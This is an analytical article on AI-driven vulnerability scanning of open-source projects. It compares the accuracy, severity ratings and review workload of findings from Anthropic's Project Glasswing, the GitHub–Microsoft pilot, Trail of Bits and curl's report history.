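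Microsoft built the specialised agents by studying past CVEs and their patches, and it does not mention excluding the 35 test cases, so the preparation may also have overlapped with the test. For clfs.sys, it wrote an extension that constructs the log files needed to trigger a flaw, and it credits this extension with part of the 96%. Another project would have to write its own extension before it could expect similar results. Microsoft reports no false positive counts for either component, so the recall figures do not show how many findings someone would have had to read.

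### What a costly proof stage can settle

Trying to prove findings at the end of a scan can cost far more than the search. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), OpenAI ran an automated system with an unreleased model on the Linux kernel in mid-October. The system found 2,300 candidate bugs, reproduced 1,700, and for 948 produced a working attack that gave an ordinary user of a standard desktop system administrator access. The run cost about $1.2 million in model fees, or roughly $1,279 per attack.

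Half an hour of triage for each candidate would have cost only about $83,000, but that is rarely enough time to tell whether a kernel bug is exploitable. If OpenAI's figures are correct, an attack produced by its system costs less than half as much as a week of a specialist's time.

Spending may also partly explain Antiproof's low yield of exploits in FreeBSD, because Antiproof spent only cents per candidate and OpenAI spent about $520. The models, targets and kind of attack also differed, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to money. Still, it suggests that a filter that discards every flaw it can't exploit cheaply will discard many exploitable ones.

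### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft used MDASH on six open-source projects. The pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports, which the companies sent privately to the maintainers. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, at most 5% of the raw findings became reports.

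A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes how Microsoft and GitHub filtered findings from an AI scan. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code of AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty, and GitHub Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab then confirmed the remaining problems by hand and worked out a fix for each before anyone contacted the maintainers. The article does not give the number of findings left after each step.

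The paper reports that the team spent about two days per project on manual checks. If that means two days of one person's time, the checks took about 96 hours, or just under an hour for each report sent. At $72 an hour, that is about $70 per report. If all seven researchers worked for two days on every project, the total is 672 hours and the cost is about $490 per report. At 96 hours, the researchers would have had less than three minutes for each of 2,000 raw findings, so software or the removal of duplicates must have eliminated most of them first.

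A study of networking software by the security company Forescout took a similar amount of time. Its researchers also confirmed 99 vulnerabilities, from 312 distinct candidates. The automated search took about 10 hours, and validation took about 80 hours, or 48 minutes per confirmed vulnerability.

The pilot moved most of this work away from the maintainers. An ImageMagick maintainer told the organisers that reading and understanding a security report usually took 30 minutes to an hour, before any work on a fix. At that rate, 2,000 raw findings would have taken the six projects 1,000 to 2,000 hours, compared with 50 to 99 hours for the 99 reports. The suggested fixes should have reduced the maintainers' work further. A Netty maintainer said the hard part was now fixing vulnerabilities in the little time maintainers have, rather than finding them.

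By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws (56%), and 14 of the fixes had appeared in official releases. This fix rate doesn't measure how many reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities, because some of the other 44 may not have been reviewed yet, and maintainers also fix defects they consider "just a bug". GitHub Security Lab claims a fix rate of 95% for its own reports, which a researcher validates by hand and which always include a proof of concept.

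## What expert review of AI findings has shown

The GitHub and Microsoft pilot sent maintainers 99 checked reports. Anthropic has had outside experts check thousands of findings from its own models, and it publishes running totals. The experts have seen only a fraction of the findings, and Anthropic decides which ones they get, so the totals may not represent the findings as a whole.

### The scan as of May 2026

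Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) describes a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. The model produced 23,019 candidates and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis, counted before anyone has triaged it.

Anthropic passes candidate vulnerabilities to one of six security research firms and reviews a small number itself. Reviewers try to reproduce each problem and assign it a new severity. If the problem is real, they check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report for the maintainers.

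By 22 May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) valid and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. The other 493 valid findings were less serious than the model had rated them, and 165 findings were false. One valid finding was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an attack that forges certificates, which would make a fake bank website look genuine to a visitor.

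Anthropic counts a finding as "valid", or a true positive, if a firm confirms the bug, even if somebody had already reported it. It also includes bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix because they fall outside the project's threat model (its statement of which attackers it defends against) or sit in code that is not normally reachable. The curl project would class many of these as "just a bug". The 90.6% is therefore close to the share of findings that are real defects, and the share that maintainers would accept as vulnerabilities is probably lower.

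Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public disclosure dashboard. On the same day, it showed slightly different figures, with 1,900 findings of all severities reviewed and 1,726 (90.8%) valid. The middle column of the table is the difference between the two sets of figures, assuming that both count the same reviews.

| | Rated high or critical by the model | Rated medium or low | All |
|---|---|---|---|
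| Candidates | 6,202 | 16,817 | 23,019 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 (28%) | 148 (0.9%) | 1,900 (8%) |
| Judged valid | 1,587 (90.6% of reviewed) | 139 (94%) | 1,726 (90.8%) |

Reviewers had looked at fewer than 1% of the candidates rated medium or low, which made up nearly three-quarters of the total. The 90.8% figure therefore applies almost entirely to findings with high ratings.

### What maintainers received

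Only 467 of the 1,726 valid findings had reached maintainers by 22 May. Anthropic had sent another 1,129 reports without outside review because the maintainers had asked for the raw findings. Mythos Preview rated 175 of these high or critical. About 70% of the 1,596 reports that maintainers received therefore had no outside review. If the unreviewed reports were as accurate as the reviewed findings, about 100 would be false, though nobody outside the projects can tell.

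The reports went to 281 projects. Some coverage, including Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, has confused this number with the number of projects scanned. "Disclosed" is also easy to misread. It means that Anthropic has told the maintainers, not the public, as Coopersmith (2026) told a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

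Anthropic had yet to disclose another 827 vulnerabilities that it regarded as confirmed and high or critical in severity. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. High or critical bugs from the scan took two weeks to patch on average, and maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported.

### Six months of finding faster than checking

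The dashboard's November update shows that the programme has grown, although part of the increase is because the totals now include findings from other Claude models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
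| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 (91% of reports) | 3,635 (71%) |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |

Between the two dates, the list gained 14,947 candidates and the reviewers checked 4,476, or about 27 a day. The number that no firm had reviewed rose from about 21,100 to about 31,600. At the same pace, reviewing those would take more than three years even if the models found nothing else. If each review took four hours at $72 an hour, reviewing them all would cost about $9 million.

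The queue after review has also grown. In May, 1,259 valid findings had not gone out as reviewed reports, and by November the number was 4,147. Some of these need no report because they duplicate known bugs or somebody has already fixed them. Hiring more reviewers would lengthen this queue unless maintainers could handle the extra reports, and they are answering a shrinking share of the reports they get.

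According to the dashboard in May, all the unvetted reports were sent at the maintainers' request. In November, Anthropic wrote that direct disclosure "also happens" when maintainers ask for it, which implies that some unvetted reports now go to people who did not ask. The dashboard notes that unvetted reports may contain false positives.

Three of the November totals, including the total number of reports, are lower than in October. Anthropic explains that it stopped counting many reported findings because they duplicated its other findings, along with some it had withdrawn. The maintainers had already received those duplicates and presumably spent time on them.

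### Extrapolating to the findings nobody reviewed

In its May update Anthropic projected that Mythos Preview was on track to have found nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities, even if it found nothing more. The calculation applies the reviewers' confirmation of high or critical severity to everything the model had rated that way:

6,202 × 62.4% ≈ 3,870

With 1,752 reviewed findings, chance alone adds little uncertainty. If those findings were a random sample, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be

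1.96 × √(0.624 × 0.376 / 1,752) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points, which puts the total between about 3,730 and 4,010.

But the formula assumes a random sample, and the reviewed findings were not one. Echo, a software supply chain company whose analysis Help Net Security reports, says the same of all 1,900 reviewed findings, so the 90.8% may describe mostly the best candidates. Anthropic would have had good reason to send the most convincing findings first, such as those with a working proof of concept, since these help maintainers most.

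The effect on the projection can be large. Since 1,094 findings are already confirmed, only the other 4,450 are uncertain. The table shows how the total changes with the share of those 4,450 that are high or critical vulnerabilities.

| Share of the 4,450 that reviewers would confirm as high or critical | Total, with the 1,094 already confirmed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 4,430 |
| 62.4% (Anthropic's assumption) | 3,870 |
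| 50% | 3,320 |
| 31.2% (half the reviewed rate) | 2,480 |
| 20% | 1,980 |

If the unreviewed findings were half as likely to be real vulnerabilities as the reviewed ones, the projection would be about 1,400 too high, which is ten times the margin of error from sampling.

Some evidence suggests the bias was not that strong. The share of findings judged valid has risen over time, whereas it should have fallen if the firms had reviewed the best candidates first and then moved on to weaker ones. Of the 4,476 findings reviewed between May and November, 95.7% were valid. However, new candidates kept arriving, many from newer models, so the firms may have kept reviewing only the most promising ones. The share also measures whether defects are real, so we can infer little from it about whether their severity ratings are accurate.

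Selection can also bias the estimate downwards. Reviewers who start with the most important and best-maintained projects would meet a lower base rate of flaws, and therefore a larger share of false findings, than they would in other projects. The projection also leaves out serious flaws that the model rated medium or low. However, duplicates can inflate the projection because it counts findings rather than distinct flaws, and Anthropic has since discovered how many of its findings were duplicates.

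### Schneier's objection and Anthropic's answer

In their April essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Lie argued that nobody could tell whether Anthropic's examples were representative without knowing how often Mythos Preview raises false alarms in its unfiltered output. The only figure then available came from security contractors, who had agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 findings. That level of agreement is impressive, but it doesn't cover the findings the contractors never saw.

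Schneier renewed the complaint after the May update, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He found it odd that almost none of the vulnerabilities had a patch, suspected "something fishy about the data", and objected to Anthropic withholding the details.

Anthropic comes closest to replying in its dashboard and explanatory notes, where it publishes the number of raw candidates and defines what it counts as a true positive. It concedes that the firms may have misjudged some findings and that the number of true positives is only one proxy for impact. It says the number of patches is a more reliable proxy, though slower to accumulate.

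None of this gives the rate Schneier and Lie asked for. The November figures show that at least 16% of the 37,966 candidates are real defects, because reviewers have confirmed that many, but the true share could be almost 99%. Anthropic could narrow this range by having a random sample of about 400 unreviewed candidates checked, which would give the false positive rate to within five percentage points. The firms have been reviewing that many roughly every two weeks.

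At least part of the shortage of patches has ordinary causes. Anthropic pointed out in May that most reports were still within the 90 days its policy normally allows before publication, that maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and that they are overloaded. The first reason no longer applies to the early reports. Even if all 629 patches known by November were for the 1,596 reports sent by May, about 60% of those reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Overload could explain this, but so could a large number of reports that maintainers consider unimportant, and the totals are not enough to separate the two explanations.

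### The public ledger and VulnCheck's audits

Publishing the details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, so Anthropic keeps a public ledger of hashes for findings it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document, and changing even one character of the document gives a different hash. The document behind each entry includes the finding's location, a description, steps to reproduce it and the severity that Claude assigned. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that neither the finding nor its severity has been changed since the hash was posted.

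The hashes on the ledger guard against quiet revisions, but only for the findings listed there. The ledger had 7,349 entries in November, compared with almost 38,000 candidates. The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared.

VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, has audited the ledger twice. In the June audit, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) counted 27 fixed findings, although the dashboard showed 88 published advisories. The one CVE he had found in Anthropic's original announcement, a flaw in FreeBSD, was missing from the ledger then but is in the November list. Ten findings were past the 90-day limit, but Anthropic had not disclosed them. Several patches also appeared to predate Anthropic's reports of the flaws, including one for an OpenSSL vulnerability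 that AISLE had found and fixed first.

His second audit followed a large update in late August. By then the dashboard listed 26,153 candidates, and Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, sorted the 2,736 that had reached the ledger:

| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported, not known to be fixed | 2,096 |
| Fixed | 202 |
| Not yet reported | 191 |
| Withdrawn | 245 |
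| Duplicate | 2 |

The dashboard listed 421 patched findings, but the ledger listed 202. The separate CVE list had 70 entries, while the main ledger had 82. Garrity suspects that Anthropic compiles the records with AI and checks them too little. Anthropic later found many uncounted duplicates, which suggests that he was right to question the bookkeeping, whether or not AI compiles the records.

Garrity also doubts the dashboard's true positive rate, then 91.4%, because withdrawn and duplicate entries outnumbered fixed ones. This argument is weaker, because the number of fixes depends mainly on how fast maintainers work. A withdrawn entry also need not be a false finding, since Anthropic withdraws an entry when somebody edits its details and creates a new one with a new hash. The 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries were only 9% of the ledger. His better evidence is that one of five Mythos findings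 in curl proved to be a vulnerability, and that 18 findings had been patched before Anthropic reported them. The number of findings patched before they are reported will probably grow, because other people run similar tools on the same code while Anthropic's findings wait in the queue.

### Severity ratings

Echo compared Mythos Preview's severity ratings for 27 findings that had received CVE numbers by May with later ratings from the maintainers and from independent scoring. The independent scoring used CVSS, the standard system for rating the severity of vulnerabilities from 0 to 10.

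| | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's rating | 8 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Later rating | 1 | 16 | 8 | 2 |

The ratings differed for 14 of the 27. Mythos Preview had rated 13 of these too high and one, a flaw in the data-processing tool jq, too low. The reviewers agreed with only one of its eight critical ratings.

One of the seven that did not was in Temporal Server, which runs long sequences of tasks for other programs and keeps different users' work in separate namespaces. Mythos Preview reported that an attacker could take control of work in other users' namespaces and rated the flaw critical. Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10, a low severity rating. The attacker's namespace must already hold a privileged internal credential, and the attack affects only tasks the attacker knows about.

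Mythos Preview rated a flaw in MinIO's storage system critical, an outside security firm rated it high, and MinIO settled on medium. To exploit the flaw, an attacker must already have a root token, a credential with the highest privileges, and would gain only the ability to read data. In both cases the defect was real, but the model overestimated what an attacker would gain beyond the access the attack already required.

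These results seem inconsistent with the 89% agreement on 198 findings. A more recent comparison on the November dashboard helps explain the gap. In it, the firms' rating exactly matched Claude's for 88.0% of the 1,868 ledger findings they had reviewed.

| Claude's rating | Findings | Firm agreed | Firm rated lower | Firm rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 (56%) | 132 | none possible |
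| High | 1,128 | 1,079 (96%) | 35 | 14 |
| Medium | 404 | 367 (91%) | 2 | 35 |
| Low | 34 | 27 (79%) | none possible | 7 |

Most of the findings are in the "high" row, where the two ratings almost always agree. Rating every finding "high" without reading any would have matched the firms' ratings 65% of the time. Agreement falls to 56% for critical ratings, which people use to decide when to drop their other work.

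Echo's sample had a larger share of critical ratings, but this explains little of the difference. If the firms' rates of agreement applied to Echo's mix of ratings, about 83% of the 27 would have matched, but only 48% did. Chance alone doesn't explain the gap either, because 14 mismatches in a sample of 27 imply a mismatch rate of roughly 34% to 69%, well above the expected 17%.

Who rates a finding matters more. Maintainers know how people deploy their software and what its privileged users can already do. Anthropic says that maintainers often apply rules Claude has not seen when it assigns a severity, so a flaw rated critical in one project may be rated low in another. The firms take some of this context into account, but MinIO's case suggests that they consider less of it than maintainers do. Similarly, Garrity's second audit found that, among findings with ratings from both Claude and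 maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers 51.3%. If maintainers lowered ratings in the same proportion across all the valid findings that Anthropic projected in May, the 3,870 would fall to roughly 3,150.

The choice of findings probably inflates the firms' agreement as well. Of the 1,587 valid findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, the firms had downgraded 493 to below "high" by May, so exact agreement in that group cannot have been above 69%. In the November table, only 57 of 1,430 such findings (4%) dropped below "high". Claude's ratings may have improved, but the selection of findings is a simpler explanation. The table covers only findings on the ledger, and Anthropic prioritizes reporting high and critical ones. A finding that the firm downgrades to medium is therefore likely to wait in the queue, where it is left out of the comparison.

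Garrity suspects that Claude gave generic severity ratings, and suggests that a prompt written by someone who knows how to judge severity would produce better ones. He also criticises Anthropic for leaving out the CVSS metrics behind each rating, such as the privileges an attack requires. With those metrics, an outsider could see whether the model's rating differed from the maintainer's because of the access required or the damage done.

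### Trail of Bits' dashboard

Trail of Bits runs a similar programme with OpenAI, called Patch the Planet, in which its engineers review the findings of models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber before they reach maintainers. In *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), Trail of Bits agrees with Garrity on severity, reporting that models given no guidance rate everything critical. A general tool for rejecting false positives helps only up to a point. Project documents that set out the threat model and severity criteria work better, especially if a file written for AI tools points to them. Trail of Bits says the security documentation of PyCA, which maintains cryptography software for Python, was "dramatically effective" at reducing false positives, but gives no counts.

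The programme's public dashboard counts each reported bug once, by how far its fix has progressed. In one version, Trail of Bits listed 2,036 potential bugs reported, of which 1,357 were "reported + confirmed", 213 had a proposed fix and 466 had a fix that maintainers had accepted. The three smaller numbers add up to 2,036, so a bug leaves the "confirmed" group once somebody proposes a fix. Dividing 1,357 by 2,036 therefore gives the share of reports without a proposed fix (67%), not the share that proved correct. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* labels the same group "Awaiting patch", by which point it has grown to 1,376 of 2,055.

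The total also includes reports that reviewers closed during triage. The three groups account for every report, so these rejected reports must be in one of them, most likely the "confirmed" group. Readers therefore cannot calculate precision or a confirmation rate from the dashboard.

Maintainers had accepted fixes for 472 of Trail of Bits' 2,055 reports, or 23%, while 12% of Anthropic's reports had a patch in November. Trail of Bits' engineers write many of the patches themselves, which the maintainers who received Anthropic's reports said they had no time to do. The comparison is rough because the projects and the bugs differ, and Trail of Bits includes minor correctness problems. Trail of Bits also counts a fix when maintainers merge it, while Anthropic counts a fix when they release it.

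Its public list also suggests that duplicates and severity are hard to manage even with experts involved. Several hundred entries concern Scapy, a Python tool for reading and building network traffic, and many describe a malformed message that stops the tool from recording. Three give a truncated TLS record header as the cause, with one rated high and the other two medium. They may be separate faults in different parts of the code, but someone has to open all three entries to check.

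Maintainers quoted by Trail of Bits are nevertheless enthusiastic. One wrote that the findings were all correct and realistic about the threat, whereas other AI-generated reports were usually right about the bug and "almost always wrong about the security model". The company chose which comments to publish, so they don't show what share of the findings maintainers confirmed. The complaint about other reports does match what Stenberg was saying about curl by October.

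## The curl project's record of AI reports, 2024 to 2026

Outsiders can follow what happens to AI findings at curl more closely than almost anywhere else, because the team publishes the reports it has dealt with, including the wrong ones, and Stenberg regularly posts totals on his blog and mailing list. The confirmation rate fell by more than two-thirds in 2025 and recovered in spring 2026, but the workload grew throughout.

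### Slop and the end of the bounty

In January 2024, Stenberg warned that reports take longer to discard when they look better and seem to have a point, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026). At the time, about one report in six described a real vulnerability. By early 2026, he put the share at one in 20 or 30, according to Brockmeier. The team was by then reading more than twice as many reports and finding fewer vulnerabilities.

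The team tried to discourage slop while still accepting reports from anyone. It added a question to the submission form asking whether the finder had used AI. Three or four people admitted it, and after that nobody did. The team also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Stenberg ridiculed bad reports in public, which helped somewhat but did not stop them. One reporter told him that this had ruined their professional life. After a long talk with that person, Stenberg said such people were often just misled and might learn, but he still defended the public ridicule.

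The curl project received seven reports within sixteen hours in the second week of January 2026. Some described real bugs but none described a vulnerability, and dealing with them "took a good while", Stenberg wrote in his newsletter *Daniel's week* of 16 January. By then the project had received twenty submissions that year.

curl had run its bounty through HackerOne since April 2019. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that it would stop on 31 January, so from 1 February curl paid nothing for reports. The project's explanation, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, was that rewards give people too strong an incentive to invent problems.

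Money was probably not the only incentive. At Stenberg's talk in February, someone from another project said its security reports had risen by 600% even though it had never offered a bounty.

### Better reports, and more of them

curl moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub when the bounty ended, and moved back on 1 March. The team had found that GitHub sent the full text of confidential reports by email, gave it no way to publish invalid ones, and had no labels for marking slop. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the flood had "dried out substantially" since the bounty ended. He couldn't tell whether this was because of the money or because the people sending slop had not yet found the new address.

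Curl began receiving large numbers of reports again. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written in April, Stenberg reported that slop was no longer a problem, that nearly every report now involved AI, and that the confirmation rate had returned to its 2024 level or slightly higher.

| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | about 15% |
| 2025 | more than double the 2024 rate | below 5% |
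| March–April 2026 | about double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| May 2026 | more than one a day, 4–5 times the 2024 rate | no figure published |

The confirmation rate recovered, but the team still had a lot of work to do. With one report a day and 15% confirmed, it confirms about one new vulnerability a week and has to reject the other six reports. In 2024 the proportion of confirmed to rejected reports was about the same, but there were only a quarter or a fifth as many of each.

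The rejected reports also changed. In the week to 11 April, the team received seven reports and confirmed one. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of 11 April 2026 that most rejected reports in that period described bugs with no security consequences, and that several recent ones had revealed only unclear documentation.

curl had dropped its bounty and changed platforms twice within a month, so its own numbers cannot show what improved the reports. Stenberg credits better tools. He told Elektroniktidningen, in *New problem*, that HackerOne had done "basically nothing new" that could explain it. His better argument is that maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, the Linux kernel and Python, told him they were seeing the same trend. They had not all changed their rules at the same moment as curl. His poll was informal, though, and people who have noticed a trend are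 more likely to answer a question about it.

### What the reports demand of the team

In his post *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg wrote that by May he was spending almost all of his days handling reports, from the first check to the published advisory.

At his 2025 estimate of 1.5 to 12 hours of labour per report, seven reports a week take about 10 to 84 hours to assess, before anyone writes a patch. The figure may be higher now, since he says better reports take longer. A finder can save the team some of that time by sending a test program that triggers the flaw and a suggested fix. Without a test program, the team has to write one. Very few finders contribute a fix.

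Stenberg typically works 50 hours a week on curl, including late evenings. He wrote that the pressure is mainly mental. The team could ignore the reports, but it feels responsible for software that runs on billions of devices, and losing control of a list of possible security problems is stressful. His wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. He was worried about his teammates and thought he might soon have to work less. He asked companies that use curl to pay for more developers, but said he did not expect much to change.

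### Five "confirmed" findings from Mythos

Anthropic offered open-source projects access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation in April 2026. Stenberg signed a contract but never got access, and after several weeks he accepted an offer to have someone else run the scan. He received the report on 6 May. It covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities".

The team had expected a long list of findings. After several hours reviewing the five it received, it accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and classified another as "just a bug". It rejected the other three as false positives because curl's documentation already describes the reported behaviour, as Stenberg explained in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

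"Confirmed" had a narrow meaning in this scan. According to the scan's notes on method, AI agents read the files in parallel, and the main session then checked every candidate against the source code. That check is a sensible test of whether the code behaves as claimed, but it is much less useful for telling whether the developers have already warned users about the behaviour, which was the deciding question for three of the five.

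The scan also listed about twenty bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, and almost none were false positives. It was therefore weaker at judging security than at reading code. The scan claimed only five vulnerabilities, so one more accepted finding would have doubled the confirmation rate from 20% to 40%, which makes the rate weak evidence about the model.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing, because he saw no evidence that it found more or deeper flaws than earlier AI tools. He also said a direct comparison would be unfair, because the earlier tools had already found the easy bugs. In the previous eight to ten months, tools such as AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl, and probably a dozen or more CVEs. He still favoured AI scanning in general. In the same post he called AI analysers significantly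 better at finding security flaws than any traditional ones, and wrote that a project that does not use them leaves flaws for attackers to find.

A second outside scan gave a similar result. In early June, a Trail of Bits engineer, working in collaboration with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and reported 22 issues. According to *Daniel's week* of 12 June, the curl team was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability. The others were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives.

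### A month without reports, then a severe flaw

The release in June fixed 18 vulnerabilities. SC Media reported in *Curl fixes 18 vulnerabilities, including a 25-year-old bug* that AISLE had found six of them, including one that had been in the code since March 2001. That bug let libcurl reuse an open connection after an application had changed the client certificate or private key, which could bypass authentication. The bug does not depend on a memory error, so a sanitizer would not have detected it.

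curl then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July. Customers with paid support contracts still got full service. Stenberg called this the "summer of bliss", and afterwards described it as possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers felt relieved within days. They returned to new features and to documentation they had neglected, and some of them travelled.

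The pause was risky because curl, as a CVE Numbering Authority, is supposed to respond within 72 hours in some critical cases. Stenberg thought the organisation above curl in the CVE system could assign a number in an emergency, and no such case arose. One person emailed him a report anyway, and he ignored it. When the pause ended, he wrote that nobody yet knew whether attackers had gained from it, but that he would be surprised if they had. No company bought a support contract to be covered in July, and he took this as a sign that commercial users were not worried either.

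On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time. She found it with OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free service for scanning important open-source projects. An attack begins when someone uses curl to upload data to a malicious server over HTTP/2. The server pauses the upload, then cuts off that transfer while keeping the connection open. curl frees the memory it used for the transfer but keeps a pointer to it. During the final clean-up, data from the server can land in that memory, and curl may then run code the attacker chose.

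The team confirmed the flaw within hours and shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six. It rated the flaw high rather than critical because a working attack would need an upload of around 135 kilobytes, knowledge of the victim's processor, and a particular memory layout, which varies between systems. A crash is the most likely outcome. The flaw was curl's first high-severity CVE since October 2023.

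This finding weakens Stenberg's May verdict but doesn't directly refute it. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the scanner uses Mythos and other Claude models, and Stenberg did not know which of them had found the flaw.

### Minor flaws move into the open

The fix came out on 14 October with fixes for 21 less serious vulnerabilities, making up the 22 that Stenberg had announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). Ten days later the team had thirteen more waiting for the next release. Stenberg had planned to catch up on a free Saturday, but about ten new reports a day arrived that weekend and in the days that followed. At 1.5 to 12 hours per report, ten reports a day add 15 to 120 hours of work daily. In *Daniel's week* of 24 October, he wrote that this onslaught had made him decide something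 had to change.

Since 26 October, people have had to report flaws of low or medium severity as public issues on GitHub. They still use HackerOne for flaws that may be high or critical. In the past few years, the team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below "high", so the new rule covers nearly all of them.

Every public report starts with a label meaning that the team still has to assess it. The label then changes to "none", "low" or "medium", as Stenberg explained in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026). Anyone can comment, and a convincing objection can reopen a decision. The team merges a fix as soon as it works, but the CVE record appears only with the next release, perhaps several weeks later. (Ordinary GitHub issues have labels and remain visible when they are invalid, so two of the team's complaints from February do not apply to them.)

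Attackers can read the reports too, which gives them slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users patch it. Stenberg called this unfortunate but unavoidable, and it is why the policy covers only flaws rated below "high". A finder might also post a severe flaw publicly by mistake, but Stenberg considers this unlikely because finders hardly ever understate a problem.

In return, the team hopes for help. Stenberg admits that each report takes no less work, but more people can now share it. He also expects better fixes. Whenever curl announces new CVEs, many researchers use their models to search for similar mistakes or gaps in the patches, and working in the open lets them do this before the release instead of after.

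### Forty-five findings from OSS Scanner

Max Dymond, a curl maintainer, enrolled the project in OSS Scanner at the end of October. Early on 5 November, the project received an automated email reporting 45 security vulnerabilities. Anthropic rated one as medium and 44 as low. The package also contained 23 ordinary bugs, which the team had not yet analysed when Stenberg described the results on daniel.haxx.se on 18 November.

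Each of the 45 findings came with a report and a test program that reproduced it, and many had a suggested patch. Stenberg filed them as public issues over several days to ease the load on his colleagues. The table shows the team's initial verdicts next to those for the two earlier scans.

| Scan | Findings | Vulnerabilities | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May | 5 | 1 | 1 just a bug, 3 false positives |
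| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June | 22 | 1 | bugs, unclear documentation, a few false positives |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 (11%) | 36 just bugs (80%), 3 not bugs, 1 backwards |

The backwards finding described curl's correct behaviour as the flaw. A maintainer who applied the suggested patch without thinking would have replaced that behaviour with an inferior one and introduced the vulnerability the patch was meant to fix.

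Of the scanner's 45 findings, 41 were defects that needed fixing, and eleven of those bugs were still open on 18 November. The other four made up 9% of the findings. Among ordinary reports earlier in 2026, an average of about 43% were "just a bug". If about 15% were vulnerabilities, as in spring, then the remaining 42% or so described no defect or were duplicates.

The scanner was much worse at identifying which defects were vulnerabilities. Five of the 41 real defects were vulnerabilities, or 12%, compared with about 26% for ordinary reports. The gap is partly due to the curl team, which had been gradually raising its requirements for low severity and now more often rejects findings that seem too far-fetched. If the team had judged six more of the 36 bugs to be vulnerabilities, the scanner would have matched ordinary reports. Six borderline cases would not be many among findings that Anthropic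 itself rated low, so the stricter threshold might account for the whole difference.

If the 45 findings were a random sample of the scanner's output, its long-run confirmation rate could be between about 5% and 24% (at 95% confidence), a range that includes curl's usual 15–16%. The share of "just a bug" findings would be between 66% and 89%, well above 43%. The batch is therefore good evidence that the scanner reports a larger share of harmless bugs than other finders do, but it doesn't show much about whether the scanner is less likely to be right about a vulnerability.

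Many of the findings describe situations that no user has ever run into, a pattern Stenberg sees in AI reports generally. libcurl has hundreds of options, and models combine them in sequences that no real application is likely to use, or that would fail in ways any developer would notice at once. The test programs show that a sequence has the stated effect, but not that anyone would ever run it.

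He also complained that the reports were too long, even for simple flaws. A few of the patches were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to work through the long report and write the fix themselves. At 1.5 to 12 hours per finding, assessing all 45 would take 68 to 540 hours, or 14 to 108 hours for each accepted vulnerability. Stenberg is glad of the bug fixes but thinks it reasonable to reconsider curl's participation if the findings remain this trivial.

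### Why curl accepted 11% when outside reviewers validated 90.6%

The security firms that reviewed Mythos Preview's high and critical findings for Anthropic had judged 90.6% of them valid by May. Much of the gap between that figure and curl's 11% comes from differences in what people counted rather than disagreement about whether the models can be trusted.

Anthropic counts every confirmed bug as valid, and by that definition 41 of the 45 findings in curl were valid, or 91%. The close match with 90.6% is a coincidence, since the two samples have little in common, but the same batch can give a different rate under a different definition. The rate for the five Mythos findings depends even more on the definition. It is 40% if only the two real defects count as valid, and would be 100% if a reviewer also counted the three documented shortcomings because the code does behave as described.

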